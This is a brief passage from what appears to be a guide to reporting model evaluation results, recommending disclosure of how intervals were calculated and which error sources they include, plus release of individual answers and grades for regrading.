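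- **Intervals:** how the tester calculated them, which sources of error they include, and how many comparisons the tester made.
- **Individual results:** every answer and grade where privacy allows, so that others can regrade them or run a paired comparison with a newer model.
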